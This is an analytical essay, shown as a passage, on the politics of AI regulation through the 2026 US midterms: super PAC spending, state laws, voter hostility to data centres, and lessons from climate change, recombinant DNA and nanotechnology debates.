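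Colorado's law still did worse than SB 53, which explicitly mentions models escaping their developers' control and is now in force. A likely reason is that SB 53 gives most of its duties to a few very large developers, whereas Colorado's law would have applied to employers, banks, landlords and hospitals. The European Union's high-risk rules, which also cover a wide range of businesses, are late too, while its rules for general-purpose models took effect on time. The number of companies that must comply with a rule seems to predict resistance better than whether the people who wrote it fear extinction.

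### The campaign to override state laws

Companies that dislike state rules can fight them one at a time or ask Congress for federal pre-emption, a national rule that overrides them all. Senator Ted Cruz tried to pass a ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Tanglis and O'Grady blame lobbyists for the lack of federal AI rules, but more than 3,000 lobbyists had not secured a majority for the ban, which suggests that lobbyists are better at stopping laws than at getting them passed.

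A general ban would have reached far beyond the laws that AI risk advocates wanted. At the time of the vote, Colorado had already enacted its law, while California's and New York's bills on the most capable models were still pending. The industry's main argument for pre-emption also depended little on what a law covered. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies said 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. This argument applies as easily to rules for mortgage software as to rules for bioweapons.

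On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. He told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that went beyond a "minimally burdensome" national approach, which led to the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado. Even after the repeal, a federal proposal of July 2026 still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, as *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes. In April the attorney general, Pam Bondi, had said the law advanced a "radical, far left worldview". Republicans had been making this kind of complaint about diversity policies for years, and they could have made it about the Colorado law whatever AI risk advocates had said.

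### Leading the Future and its rival

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws.

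Its founders took the method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars to oppose candidates who favoured strict rules and support friendly ones in both parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a new kind of corporate super PAC modelled on Fairshake. The crypto industry used this method even though nobody had warned that crypto would cause human extinction. An industry evidently needs only a lot of money and a fear of regulation to use it, so its adoption by AI companies is poor evidence that risk advocates drove them to it.

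Public First, which wants stricter rules, formed some months after Leading the Future to counter it. Its donors include Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to a related non-profit organisation on condition that none of the money goes to elections. By 2026, some of the people most worried about advanced AI were paying for campaign advertisements, which was far from quiet work.

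### The Bores primary

The two networks had their biggest fight in June 2026, over the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable AI models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal election records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

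Leading the Future spent most heavily against the legislator who wrote RAISE, a law about catastrophic risk. This is the best evidence that advocates influenced whom the industry attacked, because the network could have made its main target Rutinel, who was also running for Congress, or Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills. But a network that wants to get rid of state laws would naturally go after the legislator behind one that still mattered, whatever it was about. By June, Colorado had already repealed its law, while RAISE was due to take effect in January.

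Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry helped defeat Bores but did not clearly defeat his position. It is unclear how much the money contributed, since outside groups spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him and he still lost. The result may still deter other legislators from writing AI laws, since doing so can bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

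The race also hurt the winners. NDTV Profit reports that it mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after intense criticism from OpenAI employees. In October another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again, and Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. An old argument for keeping quiet was that campaigning would alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies, but in this case the industry's own campaign alienated them.

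### Why the win rates mislead

After the November elections, both sides claimed success. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, or 85%, with two races still undecided. Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 candidates won, or 59%, including Rutinel and Wiener. (An independent tracker cited by Stan counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, but it covered only races for the House and Senate, and Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.)

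The percentages say very little about influence, because a candidate in a safe seat will usually win without help. What matters is the number of extra wins:

$$\text{extra wins} = W - \sum_i p_i$$

where $W$ is the number of candidates who won and $p_i$ is the chance that candidate $i$ would have won without the money. Suppose that 36 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats, with a 98% chance each, and the other 12 were in even contests. They would be expected to win 35.3 and 6 races respectively, or about 41 in total, which is exactly what happened. The money would then have changed nothing. The same is true of Public First if three of its candidates were in safe seats and 14 in even contests, since that gives an expected total of just under ten.

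These splits are invented, but the first is realistic. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In the largest of those races, Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost. Her loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, so the cause may have been a bad year for the party.

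Donating to a likely winner can still make sense if the aim is access, but members of Congress do not always side with their donors. Byron Donalds, the candidate for governor in Florida, supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Leading the Future still has an easier task than Public First. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Leading the Future can succeed by keeping a minority of senators doubtful. Public First needs a majority in the House, 60 senators and a president who will sign.

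### What advocates changed

Organised opposition to AI rules would almost certainly have existed without AI risk advocates. Companies lobbied in Brussels in 2022, when there was hardly any publicity, and the Colorado law that critics fought was about discrimination. Step 3 is right to that extent, but the European lobbying showed that step 2 is less accurate. Attention probably matters because it leads legislators to draft more rules for companies to oppose.

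Advocates had less effect on when the opposition appeared than the order of events suggests. The surge in lobbying came mostly from companies that had begun to use or sell AI, so it would have followed ChatGPT even without the advocates. The super PAC Leading the Future started after federal pre-emption of state AI laws had failed and as an election year approached. Andreessen is the exception, since the warnings of spring 2023 probably led him to make his public attack some months earlier.

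In 2023 opponents talked about cults, hysteria and doomers, words that make sense only as replies to particular people. By 2026 the companies were talking about a patchwork of state laws and competition with China, and the Justice Department was talking about free speech and racial preferences. Very little in these later arguments depended on anything AI risk advocates had said. Early publicity therefore gave opponents material for some memorable insults, but they turned to other arguments once there were laws to fight.

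Advocates had the most effect on whom the industry targeted. Without people worried about catastrophic AI, there would probably have been no RAISE Act, and Leading the Future would have had to find someone else to spend $8 million against. A legislator who had written a discrimination law would have been an obvious substitute. That person would have faced much the same advertisements, but probably without $15 million from Public First, because the donors who paid for it were mostly in politics because of AI safety.

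## Data centres, jobs and the 2026 midterm elections

The super PACs fought over laws on AI models, but by 2026 many voters objected to data centres, the huge buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and often a lot of water, and most Americans did not want one nearby. If AI risk advocates caused much of this hostility, their publicity had a far larger effect than is consistent with the defence of quiet work.

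### When AI began to matter to voters

AI was still low on the public's list of problems when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey in June 2025. It first seemed to matter in elections that November, when Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia and races for Georgia's utility commission. Abigail Spanberger, the winner in Virginia, had campaigned on data centres' energy use. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, called AI infrastructure a possible "sleeper issue" for 2026.

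Those campaigns were mainly about electricity bills. The Los Angeles Times article *Promises of lower energy bills win big on election day* (2025) reports that the average residential price rose from 15.9 cents per kilowatt hour in January 2025 to 17.6 cents in August, and that rates in New Jersey rose by about 20%. Data centres were only one cause. The article also mentions reduced supply and the slow expansion of renewable energy, and an environmental campaigner blamed the Trump administration for cutting support for wind and solar power. So a candidate could campaign against high bills without any view on AI.

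Navigator Research, a left-leaning polling project, asks Americans what the president and Congress should prioritise. In September 2026, 16% named AI, more than double the share of the previous December, though the cost of living and jobs were still far ahead (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). Navigator Research's October report, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), again described AI as a rising priority that ranked behind inflation and the economy.

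AI became a priority for voters during 2026, but only for a minority of them. Journalists and officials had begun paying more attention to it about three years earlier, within months of ChatGPT's release. The open letters of 2023 came too early to be an obvious cause of the change among voters.

ChatGPT may still have been the cause, through the data centre construction that followed it. The Associated Press's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (2026) traces the building boom to the demand that ChatGPT created, and says that two years earlier few people had heard of a data centre. By August 2026, five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on data centres in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that local opponents had blocked or delayed a growing number of projects that year. Unlike a chatbot, which can reach people everywhere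 at once, a data centre takes years to plan and annoys people one district at a time, which would explain the delay.

### What people had against it

By the spring of 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48% were strongly opposed, according to Gallup polling reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). In a June poll of 4,531 people, Reuters (2026) found that 57% would oppose one in their community and only 14% were happy to have one.

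The reasons for opposition are harder to rank, because the answers depend on how pollsters ask. When Reuters asked about electricity, 77% said they were worried that AI would make it more expensive. But *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 1,000 adults explained their opposition in their own words, and only 10% mentioned utility costs. Environmental damage came first at 28%, followed by noise and other effects on quality of life at 15%, and a broad distrust of AI or the industry at 13%.

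A September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena University found a similar order of concerns. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 32% gave water or the environment as their biggest worry, 21% the effect on local communities, 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI, 10% AI regulation, and 9% local jobs and the local economy. At most about three in ten therefore gave a worry about AI itself, and most of them were probably not thinking of extinction.

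Jobs are a larger concern when people are asked about AI in general. In an October poll of more than 2,500 Americans, reported in Czech by iDNES.cz in *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, 57% considered AI bad for society. More than six in ten saw a high or very high risk that it would eliminate large numbers of jobs. Respondents were similarly worried about AI breaking into secure computer systems and about losing the ability to make their own decisions. About a third were seriously concerned that AI could lead to human extinction.

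The fear of break-ins had some basis in the news. NDTV Profit attributes growing concern in 2026 to data centres and a series of hacks carried out with AI. The two overlapped, so national polls cannot separate their effects. NBC News (2026) found in September that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported in October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. But a majority of Navigator's respondents also said they used AI at least once a day, so familiarity with the product evidently did not prevent hostility to the industry.

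### The advocates' share

AI risk advocates seem to have had little to do with the local campaigns. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the national movement largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged Elon Musk's xAI over pollution and the lack of public oversight at its data centre. An organiser in northern Florida, Jamil Davis, said that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door he knocked on. These campaigners were continuing a much older argument about who has to live beside polluting industry, and their objections to xAI did not depend on concerns about superintelligence.

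*AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026), an essay written after two attacks on Sam Altman's home that April, offers some evidence on the other side. It argues that waking the country up to AI was bound to cause a backlash, because people who come to believe that a few companies are building something that could replace or kill them will not "meekly accept" it. Yet it also criticises safety advocates for concentrating on extinction for years and ignoring jobs and mental health. When its author told people in the field in early 2025 that she was interested in the effects on work, one replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms."

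According to the essay, AI executives also publicised these concerns. Bernie Sanders made a popular video consisting largely of clips of executives telling investors and recruits that AI would replace human work, and some of them also mentioned rogue AI. Advocates deserve little credit or blame for that publicity, although they had helped persuade several of the executives that the risk was real.

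Extinction did enter the campaign, mostly as a charge against rich people. In his November victory speech, Jon Ossoff, re-elected as a Democratic senator for Georgia, said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their creation might wipe out humanity. His argument relied on those warnings, but his subject was inequality. By contrast, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, emphasised economic and political concerns. In Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, he attributed the result to fear of losing jobs, energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs".

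Some effective altruists had expected a backlash against AI. In an online discussion, one of them predicted that social media, bias, unemployment and deepfakes would turn people against AI, and wanted the movement to be ready to use the backlash. Another agreed, but would have dropped any group that made AI a partisan issue. A third could not imagine AI staying out of party politics, because too many politicians stood to gain from a fight. All three expected AI's effects on people to cause the hostility and advocates to react to it, which is roughly what happened. Advocates probably caused much of the concern about extinction but very little of the anger about data centres.

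### The votes of 3 November

Democrats won control of Congress, and opponents of data centres won nearly everywhere. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them, but other counts differ slightly. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a tally of 41 local measures, of which the industry won one, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites 44 approved restrictions. Some results were late, and trackers disagreed on what to include. For example, one Kansas measure on The Conversation's list was about battery storage. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

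The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, and about half were in Ohio. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that neighbours in Trenton, a small city near Cincinnati, collected signatures for a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. It reports that 80% of voters approved the ban. Capital B reports that more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77% of voters across all of them sided against data centres.

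People in towns that hold such votes are probably already angry, but these towns may have been less unusual than one would expect. The 77% is very close to the 76% of voters nationally who said in the NBC News exit poll that they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

Two-thirds of voters in that exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. AI and data centres were a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, said 23%, and another 33% said they were a major one. Many newspapers reported the combined figure of 56%. But AI ranked last of the five issues voters rated. Government corruption was crucial or major for 90%, and the cost of living for 89%.

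### Why the exit poll cannot explain the result

A voter who rates five issues separately can call all of them major. Navigator's September question was more demanding, and only 16% named AI. The 40-point gap is not exact because the two polls covered different people at different times, but the difference between the questions probably explains most of it. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters also found strong opposition to data centres, though voters ranked them low as an issue.

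The larger difficulty is that an exit poll can't show how many people voted differently, or stayed at home, because of AI, which is what affects the result. It records what voters say about a choice they have already made. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres may sincerely call them crucial, even though she would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

The Conversation's survey shows how much of the apparent effect may come from party loyalty. Among opponents of local data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican, a lead of 23 points. Opposition stood at 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans. Suppose the three groups were the same size, which reproduces the survey's overall figure of 65%. If every partisan voted for their own party and independents split evenly, the Democratic lead among opponents would be

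$$\frac{76-52}{76+67+52} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 points. About half of the lead could therefore appear without data centres changing anyone's vote. The rest might come from data centres, or from whatever else was pulling independents towards the Democrats that year.

The researchers did allow for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics, and still found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic. That makes it more plausible that opposition to data centres affects how people vote. But voters who have already decided to support a candidate may also adopt that candidate's view of data centres. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that in Ohio, Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown's supporters would have heard that argument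 many times before a pollster asked them about it.

Voters also had many other reasons to vote against Republicans. In CBS News's (2026) exit poll, most voters thought that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was wrong. People who called the economy bad voted for Democrats. CBS described the election as clearly a referendum on Trump, whereas an investment analyst quoted by The Free Press Journal thought it looked more like a referendum on AI. CBS's judgement deserves more weight because it had interviewed thousands of voters.

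The best evidence that data centres moved votes comes from a Republican primary in Utah, where party loyalty could not affect the result. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of the state senate, had championed an enormous AI campus in a dry part of the state. In June he lost the nomination to Stephanie Hollist by 43% to 34%, and two county commissioners who had backed the project also lost. Anger over the project was strong enough to make Adams the first sitting senate president in modern Utah history to lose a primary, though this is one project in one state, and residents were worried about water in particular.

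Politicians who turned against data centres could still lose. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, then announced a halt to new permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt "in name only", and she won. Voters may not have believed him, or data centres may have had little to do with his defeat.

### A bipartisan worry and a partisan election

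By 2026, majorities or near-majorities in both parties were hostile to data centres, though Democrats were more so. The table combines Monmouth's poll from early 2023, figures reported by Reuters, The Conversation, TechRadar and Navigator, and a September 2026 poll on the environment described in Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. TechRadar's figures group people by their 2024 vote.

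| Date | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Favour a federal agency to regulate AI | 70% | – | 36% |
| June 2026 | Oppose a data centre in their community | about 67% | – | about 50% |
| August 2026 | Oppose a data centre in their community | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| September 2026 | Oppose building AI data centres in the US | 75% | 60% | 47% |
| September 2026 | Very concerned about AI's effect on the environment | about 67% | about 50% | about 40% |
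| October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |

The partisan gap on regulation was 34 points in 2023 and 13 in October 2026, though only the first question mentioned a new federal agency. After the intervening fights, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, which suggests that those fights had not made it a Democratic cause among ordinary voters. The parties hardly differed on electricity prices.

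The environment is the exception. The share of Americans who were very concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. Much of the increase came from Democrats, among whom the share rose from about half to about two-thirds. Democrats already worried more than Republicans about the environment, and people seem to have applied their existing views to AI once they thought of it as another polluting industry.

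Politicians divided more sharply than voters. Democrats united behind the issue about a year before the election, while some Republicans changed their position late and others could not distance themselves from Trump's support for the industry. Boudreau found in September that many people trusted neither party on AI and data centres. In a *New York Times* and Siena poll that month, Republicans narrowly led in trust on data centres, 42% to 40%. But NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage among battleground voters in November. Climate Power, a campaign group that wanted Democrats to use the issue, publicised that figure, so it may be too high. If opinion did shift, it did so largely in the last two months of the campaign.

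According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, though they mostly still voted Republican. So AI was a somewhat partisan issue by November, mainly in how people voted and much less in whether they were worried.

### Where the party colour came from

The earlier partisan fight over AI was about what chatbots would say. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from 2024, describes how the meaning of "AI safety" widened. The term had already expanded from existential risk to include bias, and after ChatGPT it also came to cover the filters that companies added to reduce lies and hateful language. Some filters overcorrected. For example, an image generator adjusted to avoid showing only white professionals might produce an all-Black group of American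 founding fathers. Conservatives took this as proof that AI companies were "woke", and Musk led an effort to make "safety" mean removing such limits.

This quarrel was not about extinction, but it affected the reputation of advocates who used the word "safety". Biden's executive order then put several meanings of the word into one Democratic document. Advocates had contributed to the order, so they bear some responsibility for that association. But they did not write the filters, which Republicans would have had to complain about even without the advocates' involvement. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

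By 2026 the more damaging association was between Trump and the industry. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections, mostly to support Republicans. Trump told communities that refused data centres that they would become "backwards and poor". His closeness to technology billionaires let Democrats tie AI to issues on which they already wanted to attack him. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a convenient proxy for larger arguments about inequality and corporate power. Alex Roark, a former federal communications official, said much the same after the vote, and added that many data centres had arrived under non-disclosure agreements, without the community having a say.

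Between 2024 and 2026, the partisan complaint about AI shifted from Republicans saying that AI safety was aligned with the left to Democrats saying that AI companies were aligned with the right. Advocates played a modest part in the first complaint and almost none in the second, except possibly through their work with Sanders. But the candidates who won in Ohio and Texas talked about power bills and permits.

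### Two studies of AI and party politics

Two large survey studies tested whether politicians could turn worry about AI into political action. The more recent, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues' *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (March 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, with a pre-registered analysis plan. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, were pessimistic about jobs and wanted governments to act. The researchers then showed them competing political accounts of AI's economic effects, and measured their policy preferences and whether they signed real petitions on Change.org.

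The political accounts moved opinions in the expected direction but made people less likely to act. They also reduced support for the most extreme petitions, so the public became less polarised. Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicians had good reason to hesitate before raising the subject. Eight months later, politicians in both parties were competing to oppose data centres, and voters approved nearly every restriction put to them.

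The study could still be right. It tested arguments about the whole economy, where there is no agreed remedy, while voters in Trenton were deciding about particular buildings and could stop them with one vote. Battiston and colleagues also measured the average respondent, but a citizens' initiative needs only a few determined people to collect signatures, and everybody else then just has to turn up to vote. A politician's speech about automation could easily discourage most listeners while a few neighbours organised over a water supply. The study is better evidence about campaigns on jobs, which by November had led to far fewer concrete votes than data centres had.

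*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reaches a different conclusion about polarisation. In its survey, 6,056 Americans and Canadians answered questions about whom AI would help and hurt, and a statistical method called latent class analysis grouped people with similar patterns of answers. A substantial group expected AI to harm consumers and to replace workers' skills instead of adding to them. These people preferred policies that delay job losses to those that help workers adapt. Such beliefs already divided voters along party lines. According to the study, politicians could easily exploit this division.

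Each study fits part of the November results. Voters split by party when they chose members of Congress, as the second study would suggest, but much less when they voted on a data centre in their own town. Neither study tested a message about extinction, but both found that people were worried about AI's economic effects before any campaign had organised them. This is further evidence that the hostility did not depend on advocates. The preference for delaying job losses also supports the concern, raised in 2023, that anger over jobs might produce laws that do not make advanced models safer.

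## Earlier technologies and experiments on framing

Nobody ran a public campaign about extinction risk in the years before ChatGPT, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would have settled how people understood AI. Other cases offer partial evidence. Scientists warned the public early about climate change and genetic engineering, and researchers studied opinion on nanotechnology before most people had heard of it. Political scientists have run experiments on whether the first account of an issue keeps its influence once a rival account appears.

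### Climate change

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. Few Americans had heard of it before that summer, according to *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013). The parties were still close on the issue, and George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to act on the greenhouse effect. The conditions therefore largely matched those in the rival claim, since climate scientists warned the public about safety before either party had taken a side.

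Opponents organised almost at once. The Global Climate Coalition, whose members included oil, coal and car companies, formed in 1989 to resist limits on emissions. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, describe a broader countermovement of conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians that took shape around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. They argue that its members saw international environmental rules as a threat to free markets. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders began attacking climate science directly.

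Voters divided later than politicians did. The polling company Gallup has asked for many years whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The 1998 figures below come from Guber and the others from McCright and Dunlap.

| Year | Democrats who say the effects have begun | Republicans who say so | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
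| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |

Ten years after Hansen's testimony, Democrats and Republicans gave the same answer when asked whether warming had begun. Over the next twelve years they moved 42 points apart. About two-thirds of the widening after 2001 came from a fall in the share of Republicans who believed warming had begun, and most of that fall happened after 2007.

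Polls that asked about worry show a similar pattern with slightly different dates. In Gallup polls, Guber found virtually no difference between the parties in 1990, a modest one in 2000 and a wide one in 2010. She also scored people's total worry about six environmental problems from 0 to 18. Other things being equal, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

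So early publicity did not prevent the split. It may have delayed it, since voters stayed together for several years after politicians had divided. A simpler explanation for the lag is that many voters weren't following the argument, so they couldn't take sides and would have stayed undivided for a while even if Hansen had not testified. In 1992, 22% of Americans told Gallup that they did not understand the issue at all.

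The pattern among informed voters supports this explanation. McCright and Dunlap pooled ten years of Gallup polls. Among people who said they understood global warming very well, 79% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought it had begun, a gap of 42 points. Among everyone else the gap was 18 points. Guber found the same pattern in how much people worried about it in 2010, and concluded that voters sort themselves by party as they pick up "elite cues", signals from the politicians and commentators they trust. An earlier study of the 1997 debate over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, had found the effect strongest among people who knew little, but by 2010 the well-informed had clearly moved furthest apart. Explaining the problem to more people will not keep them in agreement if their leaders already disagree about it.

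Guber goes further and suggests that publicity made things worse. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, released the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize the next year. According to *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S*, an article in the magazine *Environment*, 2007 looked like a tipping point, as many companies were coming to accept limits on emissions. Republican belief then fell by 17 points in three years. Guber thinks it tempting to say that activists such as Gore "emboldened the opposition", since a Democratic politician had become the face of the issue. But the organised opposition was already more than fifteen years old, so Gore cannot have created it. He may have helped to make the issue partisan, but a deep recession and the election of Barack Obama, who wanted climate legislation, fell in the same three years, so the dates cannot separate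 his effect from theirs.

General polarisation also explains part of the split. Democrats and Republicans drew apart over air pollution, toxic waste and tropical forests too, though no politician was tied to those issues as Gore was to global warming. This counts against the rival claim that a long head start protects a framing, because clean air and water had enjoyed favourable publicity and support from both parties since about 1970. The head start may have softened the division, which was narrower for these problems than for global warming. The early agreement also lasted longer in law than in public opinion, since the Clean Air Act of 1970 is still in force.

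A spring 2023 essay, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, uses Guber's results to argue that AI risk advocates should win people over before their beliefs harden. It notes that opinions about AI risk were still weak and did not follow party lines. The same was true of global warming in 1990. The essay sensibly advises advocates to show respect and avoid overstating their certainty, but the climate record gives little reason to think that beliefs formed early and gently would have held once party leaders told their voters something else.

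### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, for instance by putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines.

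About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with journalists present. They agreed to match precautions to risk. Harmless experiments would need only ordinary care, riskier ones would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would be postponed. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. The Future of Life Institute chose Asilomar for its 2017 conference on AI.

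Here the people who announced a hazard also framed it, and their framing became rules within two years. Their circumstances helped a great deal. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law by threatening to withdraw money. Berg and his colleagues could name the experiments they wanted to stop, and nobody had to give up anything for long. As years passed without an accident and tests suggested the risks were smaller than feared, the NIH relaxed its guidelines.

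Commercial interest was also weak, though growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974, and Genentech, the first company built on it, opened in 1976. Few investors had money at stake when the rules were written. A company executive would have had far more reason to object in 1985. In any case, the guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding.

The scientists lost control of the argument once it reached a city. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard biologists opposed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings at which he questioned whether scientists should judge the safety of their own work. The city council stopped such experiments for three months, later extended the halt, and appointed a review board of residents who were not specialists in the field. The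 board spent months questioning experts on both sides. In early 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and in February the council passed an ordinance that did so.

The Asilomar meeting had dealt with how to contain microbes, and its organisers had deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The debate in Cambridge turned to who should make such decisions. Publicity had therefore produced an opponent the scientists had not expected, who wanted stricter control. It had the same effect in Congress, where members introduced a series of bills in 1977 and 1978. Many biologists, including some who had called for caution in 1974, lobbied against the bills, and none passed.

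The episode is some of the best evidence that early warning can work, but the scientists mainly addressed their own profession and its funder. The public learned about it from newspapers and had little say in the guidelines. Cambridge's ordinance also came from a slow local inquiry, which was very different from the national publicity in the rival claim.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology involves making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its supporters in government remembered the fights over nuclear power and genetically modified food and wanted to involve the public early. A 2003 US law called for regular public discussion through methods such as citizens' panels. Hardly anyone was paying attention to nanotechnology at the time, so there was plenty of time for these discussions.

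*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 experiment on how opinions of nanotechnology would change as people learned more about it. Of 1,862 Americans in a demographically balanced online panel, more than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. In the group that received no extra information, 81% of those familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those unfamiliar with it. Many observers had inferred from similar polls that opinion would improve as knowledge spread.

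To test this inference, Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,500 participants only a short definition to read. Another 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medicines and cheaper energy, and one on possible dangers, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where higher scores were more favourable. The researchers had also measured participants' values. "Individualists" dislike interference with markets and private choices, while "communitarians" put more weight on collective welfare. "Hierarchs" respect established authority, and "egalitarians" distrust it as a source of inequality.

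| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The average did not move, because people with different values drew opposite conclusions from the same two paragraphs. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists without the information, and clearly less favourable with it. The total swing was 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. Individualists were also more likely to know about nanotechnology already, which helps explain why the informed minority liked it.

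These are small effects in a fairly small group, and Kahan and colleagues used a lenient statistical test. The difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant. Still, the experiment suggests that a balanced introduction can start to divide people before any politician comments, so informing the public early would not guarantee a shared view. The researchers later published the work in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008).

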